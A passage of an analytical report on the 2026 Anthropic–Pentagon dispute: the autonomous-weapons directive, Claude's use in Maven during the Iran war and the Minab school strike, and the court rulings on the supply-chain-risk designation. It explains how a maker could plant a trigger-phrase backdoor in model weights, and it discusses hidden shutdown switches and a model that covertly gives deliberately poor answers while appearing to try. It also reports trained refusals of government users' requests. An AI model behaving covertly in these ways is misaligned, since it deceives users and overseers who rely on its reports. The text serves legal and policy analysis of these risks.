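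The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

The firmer requirements concern testing and approval. The military must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering,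 is one of those who must approve it before development. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need".

The most important exemption from the senior reviews is for supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle by shooting down objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle.

The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted when the current version appeared. Just Security knew of no report that offensive ones were in use and considered the natural reading to be that the military does not currently authorize them, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. Even if that reading is right, three officials could approve such weapons without any change to the policy.

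Such a loose standard also weakens the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, which applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

The directive also requires a new senior review if engineers change the algorithms in an approved autonomous weapon so substantially that the weapon falls outside its original approval. But Palantir could replace Claude in Maven without such a review, because Maven is only advisory.

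### Whether the Pentagon revised it in 2026

The requirement for human judgment is in the directive, which was still in force in June when the president ordered an update to it. Hegseth's January memorandum set out a strategy, so Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) was premature in claiming in early March that the memorandum had "apparently" removed the requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* more carefully reads the memorandum as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

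In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing the text.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department in June to ask how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire, including in target recommendations as well as weapons. The current directive covers a weapon system that points out possible targets to its operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a separate program that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the bigger change of treating the software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its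 own right. The military would then have to test and review a program like Maven much as it does a missile.

Meanwhile, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it by 2 December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

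### Would a language model make the decision?

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons only for now, because he thought current models were too unreliable. Li and colleagues tested models on past wars and found that they rarely became more cautious when their information was poor, which supports his view.

Those tests used written scenarios, so they do not measure how a weapon would perform in the field, and newer models may do better than the early 2026 models tested. People also break the law of war, but a confused officer can refuse to fire, and a model that rarely detects bad information will not reliably do so.

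Michael replied that a person may be too slow. In the December talks, he gave the example of hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States. A hypersonic missile travels at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometers a second near sea level. It covers its last 100 kilometers in roughly a minute, which is too little time for a person to study each missile before deciding.

He was right that the defense must be largely automatic in that last minute, but a language model is a poor choice for it. To hit a missile, the defender has to update the missile's track from radar many times a second and calculate where an interceptor can meet it. Specialized fire-control software does this quickly and in a way that engineers can test. A language model composes its answer piece by piece, and the answer may vary from one attempt to the next. It could be useful earlier, for example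 to summarize launch warnings or compare plans for placing the interceptors.

Anthropic's restriction also probably would not have applied, since shooting down a missile with nobody aboard is not obviously "lethal" autonomous warfare. Michael's complaint about the wording was still reasonable, because a commander should not have to decide whether the restriction applies while the missile is in the air.

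A drone swarm attacking a base raises the same problem. If 40 drones approach at 50 meters a second and the base detects them 5 kilometers away, the defenders have 100 seconds, or 2.5 seconds for each drone. No operator can approve every shot at that pace. A supervised gun that fires at drones would probably qualify for the directive's exemption. Here too, software that reads radar or camera data would normally pick the target.

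The answer changes if the swarm belongs to the attacker. Suppose a commander tells 40 armed drones, in plain English, to clear a ridge, and a language model turns the order into instructions for each drone. If the commander has marked six vehicles, the model only relays the commander's choice. But if the model has to work out which people on the ridge are enemy soldiers, it is selecting the targets, and its reliability matters a great deal. The scenario is plausible, since the Pentagon held a contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, from which Google withdrew in February.

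The need for speed is a good argument for automatic defenses, but it does little to show that the Pentagon needed Claude to make the decision. Anthropic's argument is strongest for the attacking swarm, which has more time and could target people.

### What became public about Claude in the war with Iran

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven with Claude and other AI tools to speed up operations, help generate "points of interest" and help staff make decisions, according to Manson and Chang (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

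The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) went further and reported that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. This differs from generating points of interest, because a point of interest is a place to examine and a target is a place the military may attack. Both descriptions attribute the work to several tools together. The source who told CBS News that Claude mainly summarized intelligence reports may have been describing an earlier step in the same process, since a summary of 300 reports can easily become a list of places to examine.

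The public still doesn't know how many of the 13,000 targets passed through Claude. The totals also don't show how much Claude sped up targeting, because planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, and nobody has published a comparison with a campaign run without it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war and the day after Hegseth announced the designation, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, finds in *USIR260228a* (2026) that the attack killed at least 157 people, all of whom the group identified by name. They included 123 children, none older than 13. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and some of the adults killed were parents who had come to collect their children.

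Estimates of the death toll have varied. An Iranian prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April, down from an earlier official figure of 168. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March.

Investigations by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The Intercept cited two US officials who said a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. Reports in March also blamed outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of an attacker.

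More details came out in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had warned staff to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". In a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, an official said that independent investigators had given Central Command their findings in April. The official blamed the delay since then on the need to look further into failures that went back years.

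The Pentagon has not released the findings. By June the government had not formally admitted harming civilians at the school, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Hegseth had promised to release the findings at the "appropriate time". Amnesty International USA noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill limiting his travel funds until he did so. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026). In October, Crust News (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the nearly finished document would be released after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

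None of this shows that AI helped select the school. In May, the senior official who described the trial of replacement models declined to address the question because of the investigation. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that this use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

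The Next Web found those statements hard to reconcile, since a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether a person really decided. That objection is only partly right, because the restriction depends on who selected and approved the target. Claude could have summarized an old report on the site, or even proposed the site as a target, without breaking the restriction. A Tomahawk's operators normally choose where it flies. But Amodei could not see who had approved this strike or how, so he was assuming that the military had followed its usual practice.

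The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes too far in its title. According to its own explanation, nobody is certain how the military used Claude. To settle the matter, investigators would need the target file's history: the date of the intelligence, any summary or proposal Claude produced, and the name of whoever dismissed the warnings.

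On the published evidence, the strike could have happened without any language model. An old record described the site wrongly, a program flagged the record as old, and people went ahead anyway. AI might have made them more likely to go ahead by speeding up the surrounding work, or a model might have caught the mistake if someone had asked it to look for recent signs of a school.

### "No autonomous weapons" still allows AI in targeting

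Anthropic's restriction allowed Claude to search intelligence for possible targets, propose a building, rank its importance, suggest a weapon and draft the file for approval, but a person had to decide whether to attack. Amodei did not regard these uses as a loophole, and told Bloomberg that he supported making the US military more effective, including its ability to hit more targets, because he believed strength deters wars.

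The contract dispute had little bearing on how the military is known to have used Claude in Iran, because both Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's allowed that use. Objections to AI in targeting apply to both sides' terms, and the Pentagon's switch to other models did not address them.

The restriction also did not specify how carefully the person had to decide. An officer who studied a target for an hour and one who clicked "approve" after five seconds would both satisfy it.

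### How long an officer has for each target

If one officer reviews *n* proposals an hour, each gets 3,600/*n* seconds. Extra reviewers increase the time in proportion.

| Proposals an hour | Seconds for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed to give each ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 1 |
| 30 | 120 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 120 | 30 | 20 |

Suppose an officer gets 60 proposed targets an hour. In the minute available for each, the officer can read the summary, look at a picture and check the address against a list of schools and hospitals. If a school is still recorded as a barracks, the target may pass all three checks. Finding the mistake might take a recent satellite image or a call to an analyst, and the officer has no time for either.

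Suppose also that 2% of the proposals are wrong. In a 12-hour shift the officer sees 720 proposals, of which about 14 are wrong. If the officer catches half of those, seven get through. A low error rate makes the work harder in one respect, because an officer who sees only one wrong proposal in 50 learns to expect the machine to be right.

Central Command's figures do not prove that anyone worked like this. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in about 38 days is one about every four minutes, but these are rates of strikes, not reviews. Several teams presumably worked at once, and staff may have checked many targets weeks earlier. The figures also leave out any proposals that reviewers rejected. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which seven people at a time could cover in a day. A headquarters can staff that, so a fast pace does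 not necessarily mean careless review. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

### Relying too much on the machine

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned in Manson and Chang's article that targeting could become so fast that human approval amounts to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" AI could give officers more time to think, but he expects competitive ones to use it to make more decisions instead of better ones.

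Both were giving opinions, but there is experimental evidence for the general problem. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored simulated flight instruments, and some students had an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The size of the effect may be different for targeting officers using Claude, because they are trained and Claude is much more complex than the aid.

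During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew fired. The Patriot is a defensive weapon supervised by a human, the arrangement that seems most reasonable when an attack leaves little time to respond.

If CNN's sources are right, the failure at Minab was of a different kind, because people ignored a machine's warning. Time pressure could plausibly have caused both kinds, since it tempts people to accept a proposal and to dismiss an alert that would delay it. More warnings would not help much if officers can click past them. The software could instead block any strike based on intelligence older than a set limit until someone rechecks that intelligence.

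### What the coverage in May got right

Bloomberg's article on the 25 users, republished by The Star, was mainly about replacing a supplier, but it also covered the war with Iran, the school and the ethics of military AI. It correctly reported that the military relied heavily on Claude in Maven for classified operations against Iran, and that the full extent of Claude's use in targeting was not public, which was still true in December.

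The article also reported warnings from several human rights groups that AI is unpredictable and works at great speed and scale. The unpredictability is well supported, including by the official's own remark that different models responded differently to the same prompts. Central Command's totals show the scale of the campaign. Nobody has shown publicly that AI led to more civilian deaths per strike than older methods would have. The claim in Trump's June memorandum that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" also lacks public evidence. Testing either claim would require the rate of mistaken strikes with and without the software.

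The groups also asked whether AI could be used in a way that limits harm to civilians, the wounded and people who surrender. For the wounded and people who surrender, the question applies mostly to autonomous weapons. A soldier can surrender seconds before an attack, and a weapon acting alone would have to detect that. A program that proposes buildings as targets hours earlier can't detect a surrender that hasn't happened yet, so the duty to recognize it falls on whoever carries out the strike.

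Anthropic's guardrails were in force on 28 February and, by Amodei's account, did not forbid this kind of use, though a reader of such coverage could easily conclude that they might have saved the school.

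## Whether a supplier's restrictions can make it a supply chain risk

Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly and wrote them into its contracts. The Pentagon nonetheless designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress passed to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713, which has similar but broader wording.

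### The two definitions

Both laws define the risk as the chance that someone will interfere with a product so that it spies on its users or fails. The quotations from Section 3252 below come from Judge Lin's order, and those from Section 4713 come from the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
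| What they might do it to | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, at any stage from design to retirement |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the information on it |

An American company counts as "any person", but it would have to do something hostile to become "an adversary". To "subvert" a system means to undermine it, while "manipulate" can also mean ordinary handling, as when a pilot manipulates the controls.

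Even if a case meets the definition of supply chain risk, both laws also require the defense secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### What Congress was worried about

Section 3252 began as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. The Senate committee behind it feared that the "globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack, such as through counterfeit or malicious code from a supplier. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Lin wrote in her March injunction ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that nobody had applied the supply chain risk label to a domestic company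 before.

Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and "other bad actors", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the legislative history points to threats other than a contract dispute. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described the law as rarely used, so the judges presumably had few earlier uses to guide them.

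This history helps Anthropic but does not settle the case, because legislators often write laws broader than the problem that prompted them, and courts usually apply the text as written.

### Michael's memorandum

The government's written case consisted of Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He had been negotiating with Amodei for three months when he wrote it.

Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contracts, and that this met the definition in Section 3252. He also said that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Bot Mutiny quotes him on the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Guardrails are the limits on what a model will do, and weights are the numbers, learned in training,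 that determine its answers. He warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

He then explained how a "potentially manageable" negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, and become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude. These are all things that people at Anthropic said or asked for, not changes in Claude.

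A customer might reasonably replace a supplier that had become hostile, even without finding anything wrong with its product, because the supplier might still have access it could misuse. The Pentagon therefore had to show that Anthropic had such access.

By the summer the government's lawyers had largely given up on showing this in California. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on distrust of the company. Sharon Swingle, who argued the Washington case for the government, also suggested that the main issue was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This worry is more reasonable than sabotage, since Anthropic had set limits before and could add more. But officials elsewhere in the government were less distrustful. On 17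 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

Only one of Michael's complaints concerned a real operation. After US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid.

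According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations", although the contract with the Pentagon's main contractor "clearly permitted" it. He wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. In a court declaration two weeks later, he said one unnamed executive had made the comment to a software vendor.

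Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and elsewhere called the question routine. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's own evidence to the D.C. Circuit included press reports that it had "raised concerns" with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid, which sounds like more than a routine question.

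Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had been asking if Claude was good enough for the job, if the use was legal or moral, or something else. She found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation". He concluded that it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". His account is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum. Michael thought the contract clearly permitted the use, and Amodei had raised no objection to it, so they agreed on the central point. A supplier's question can still unsettle a customer who depends on that supplier, especially if nobody explains the question for weeks, but this one is very weak evidence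 that Anthropic would disable its software.

### Can a maker change or stop a model on a closed network?

Anthropic has no remote access to a copy of Claude on a classified network, and the government did not dispute this before Judge Lin. The copy is a set of weights that stays the same until an administrator replaces it. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in April. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time".

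Most of Michael's worry about drift is unfounded for the same reasons. An installed model does not take in new data from Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot make it worse that way. It can become less useful as the world changes. For example, a model trained in 2025 cannot name a militia formed in 2026 unless someone supplies the name. But this happens to every supplier's model, and installing a newer version fixes it.

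Anthropic influences Claude mainly through training, before delivery. Katsas wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain uses, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow what it calls a constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The effects of this training are part of the model's weights, so Claude can decline a request on a classified network without any signal from Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't find out.

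Katsas added that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example, but those involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

The two restrictions also differed from these trained habits because they existed only in the contract. Claude Gov's privacy training might have led it to refuse some surveillance tasks anyway, but nobody has shown that it did. The majority's concern makes more sense as a prediction that Anthropic could train the restrictions into a later model if it lost the argument over the contract.

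A maker could also plant something harmful in the weights before delivery. For example, it could train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt and then give wrong answers. The model would need no outside connection, though the phrase would have to get onto the network, perhaps in a document that an analyst loaded. Testing is a poor defense. If the phrase were eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and a million test prompts, each with a different string, would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of including it.

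The government's lawyers therefore had a point when they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But OpenAI, Google and xAI could plant a hidden phrase just as easily. Judge Lin observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could add unwanted functions undetected. The Pentagon was also auditing the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or accidental intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any.

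The two courts' views of the technology diverge over new versions. The Pentagon decides when to install one and can test it first, so a bad version cannot arrive unannounced during a raid. Judge Lin therefore did not consider worries about future models urgent. But the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", Katsas wrote, so it eventually has to take whatever Anthropic has trained.

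Both are right about the period they are considering. The Pentagon is safe from its supplier over a week, but over two years it depends on how the supplier trains its models. Two years is also enough time for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which it could do without labeling any supplier a supply chain risk.

### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On that reading, the law does not cover a supplier that openly states what it will not sell.

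The government answered that Anthropic's public hostility and an employee's question about the raid made later sabotage more likely. Judge Lin called this an "inferential leap" that nobody had explained. Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly, and the employee had only asked a question. Lin thought sabotage would be a surprising end to months of "cordial" negotiations.

The government also asked her to defer to the Pentagon's expertise in predicting risks. She replied that even with the greatest possible deference, there was no articulable reason to suspect a covert act. She wrote that the limits Congress had put on the secretary's power would be meaningless if stubbornness or probing questions could turn a supplier into an adversary.

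Under her reading, the law can apply to American companies, and officials can act before anyone has planted malicious code, because the law covers what an adversary "may" do. The Pentagon would still need some reason to expect sabotage, such as unexplained code or a secret tie to a foreign intelligence service.

### The majority and the dissent on Section 4713

In April, when the D.C. Circuit's judges declined to suspend the designation, they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, they disagreed about whether such conduct could count as manipulation.

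Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used dictionary meanings, under which to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither implies a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, Anthropic meets the definition because it arranges Claude's design so that Claude declines some tasks.

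The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so Judge Karen Henderson concluded that it means something similar, namely "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also relied on the law's legislative history. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her position in its summary of the case, saying she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition.

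"Maliciously" modifies only the introduction of unwanted functions, and Congress would not have needed the word if every verb in the list already required malice, which favors the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" favors the other side, because it suggests that the earlier items are examples of manipulation, and all of them are things an attacker does.

The majority seems right about motive. A pacifist engineer who secretly disables a missile has sabotaged it, even if the reason was noble. But hiding an act is part of what a company does, not why it does it. According to CCIA, the majority also rejected a requirement of secrecy, and its distinction between what a company does and why does little to justify that.

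The dictionary meaning is also too broad. Every software company skillfully designs its product to control how it works. If that is manipulation, the definition covers almost every supplier, and suppliers are protected only by the law's other conditions, which require that the exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

The majority did not apply those conditions strictly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that a customer who dislikes a model can choose not to buy it. Katsas held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the trouble of examining every main contractor's every use of Claude. Judge Lin, by contrast, found that the California record contained only boilerplate statements that milder measures were unavailable and didn't discuss any specific measure.

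Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Why the majority saw no conflict with Judge Lin

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about Section 3252. The definition she applied is narrower than the one in Section 4713, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit alone the power to review designations under Section 4713, so her decision could not control the majority's.

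This is coherent as a matter of statutory wording. Openly training a model to refuse some tasks might be manipulation by "any person" without being subversion by "an adversary". Congress already had the older definition when it wrote the 2018 law, and it changed both terms. Judges usually assume that such a change is deliberate.

The courts disagree more about the evidence. Looking largely at the same memorandum, Judge Lin called the designation "baseless", while Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support". Much of the difference comes from what each law required the government to prove. Judge Lin looked for a reason to expect sabotage and found none. The majority needed only a risk that Claude would not do what the Pentagon asked, which Anthropic itself had acknowledged. But the statutes do not explain why the courts' accounts of the Venezuela query differ. The courts also disagreed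 over whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech, which is a constitutional question.

### Four hard cases

Only some of the answers below come from the rulings. The courts decided Anthropic's own case, and the other entries extend their reasoning.

| What the supplier does | Section 3252, as Judge Lin reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it | Section 4713, as Judge Henderson reads it |
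|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a shutdown switch in the model | Yes, a risk | Yes | Yes |
| States a limit in the contract | No | Yes, if it can build the limit into the model; otherwise unclear | No |
| Openly trains the model to refuse some requests | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Stops selling updates | No | Unclear | Probably not |

Suppose a company secretly trains its model to stop working when it reads a certain phrase. The laws were made for this kind of case, and all the judges would presumably agree that they cover it. The switch is a risk even if the company only wants to be able to stop a massacre, because it is covert and someone else might discover the phrase. If the company discloses the switch, the majority's reading would still cover it, since the company has designed the model so that it can deny the product's function. Judge Henderson's reading probably would not, because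 there is no deception. Most buyers would refuse the model anyway once they knew about the switch.

An openly stated contract limit doesn't by itself change what the software does. Judge Henderson wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation if it is "willing and able to enforce" limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The ability to enforce therefore matters, and Anthropic had no such ability on the installed copies. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over future training. That reasoning would work less well against a supplier that cannot build its limits into the product, such as a company that licenses maps on condition that nobody uses them for targeting. But the majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow, and a license condition like that one would still fit this meaning.

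All the large commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading applies to every company that replaced Anthropic. OpenAI's live filters give it more power over a working system than Anthropic had. Under Section 4713, these companies differ from Anthropic mainly in that Hegseth has not designated them. Bot Mutiny reports Judge Henderson's warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give in to Hegseth or risk the same designation.

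The answer should depend on whether the user can see the refusal, but the majority's test does not make this distinction. If Claude declines an analyst's request, the analyst knows and can use another tool. A model trained to give deliberately poor answers on some subject while appearing to try would leave the analyst with a false report. This covert behavior would probably count as subversion under Judge Lin's reading and as deception under Judge Henderson's.

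A company might leave the installed copy of its model alone but refuse to sell the Pentagon any newer versions. The installed model would keep working but slowly fall behind, which Katsas described as being trapped in amber. Section 4713 covers interference with a product's "distribution" and "maintenance" as well as its design. A court using the majority's dictionary definitions could therefore say that the company had arranged its distribution to refuse the Pentagon a working product, and treat the refusal to sell as a security threat. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, although the "operational uncertainty" he complains of would be at least as great in that case.

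Designation would also be a strange remedy for the risk that a supplier might withhold updates. Excluding a supplier with a hidden switch removes the switch, but in this case exclusion guarantees that the updates will stop, and the Pentagon gains at most a say in when that happens.

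## Whether the designation was unlawful punishment

The government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it may not punish a company for criticizing it. Anthropic says the Pentagon punished it for its criticism and didn't first give it a fair chance to respond. Judge Lin agreed with both claims in August, but the D.C. Circuit rejected both in September.

### The course of the two lawsuits

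Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, five days after it received notice of the designations. Lawfare explained that only the D.C. Circuit could review the Section 4713 designation, which Anthropic had 60 days to challenge. The California suit covered Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's post of 27 February and the Section 3252 designation.

The California case moved faster. Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the filing. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

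Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case. The judges refused on 8 April in a four-page ruling, finding that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they did not say that Anthropic would lose the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them as calling the questions it raised "novel and difficult", including what makes a threat urgent enough to shorten the usual procedure.

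The same three judges heard argument on 19 May. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. Henderson was sharply critical of Hegseth's decision. Two days later the judges asked for more briefs. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. On 24 June, the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first, and the lawyers kept filing briefs until August.

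Judge Lin held her final hearing on 30 July, and Parloff (2026) covered it live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin ruled on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September.

### What counts as retaliation

A First Amendment retaliation claim has three elements. The speaker must have said something the amendment protects, the government must have seriously harmed the speaker, and it must have done so because of the speech.

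The courts described the third element differently. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, which binds Judge Lin, the speech must be a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's action. If it was, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have. Suppose an agency drops a caterer who has raised prices and written an angry newspaper column about the agency. If the column was a substantial reason, the agency loses unless it can prove that it would have dropped the caterer over the prices alone.

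The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The law professor Eugene Volokh reprinted the majority's reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority found "no causal connection" at all, so it would presumably have reached the same result under the Ninth Circuit's rule.

The other two elements were easier to establish. The government told Judge Lin that the case involved no speech because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation. She rejected this, citing a Supreme Court decision on public-sector unions that treated some bargaining positions as speech on matters of great public concern. The D.C. Circuit majority also held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, so the disagreement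 is about what caused the exclusion.

### The evidence of motive

| Evidence | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority, in the passage that Volokh reprinted |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Links the penalty to Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" | Harsh language, but the complaint is about the refused term |
| Timing | The threat came after the dispute reached the press, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal | The Pentagon tolerated two years of advocacy and acted only when talks failed |
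| Contract talks | Michael's "very close" on 4 March is hard to square with a fear of sabotage | The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons, so the essay was not the reason |
| Threat to compel supply | Treats Claude as essential, which undercuts the claim that it was dangerous | Not discussed |
| Michael's memorandum | Gives Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason | Not discussed |

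Michael's memorandum is the strongest evidence for Anthropic because it contains the Pentagon's official reasons. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and that the risk grew as the company behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin called these passages direct evidence of the Pentagon's motive.

If the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because of its public statements, those statements were still a cause of the designation, even if this hostility made sabotage more likely, as the government claims. The government would need to justify acting on them, and denying the connection would not do that.

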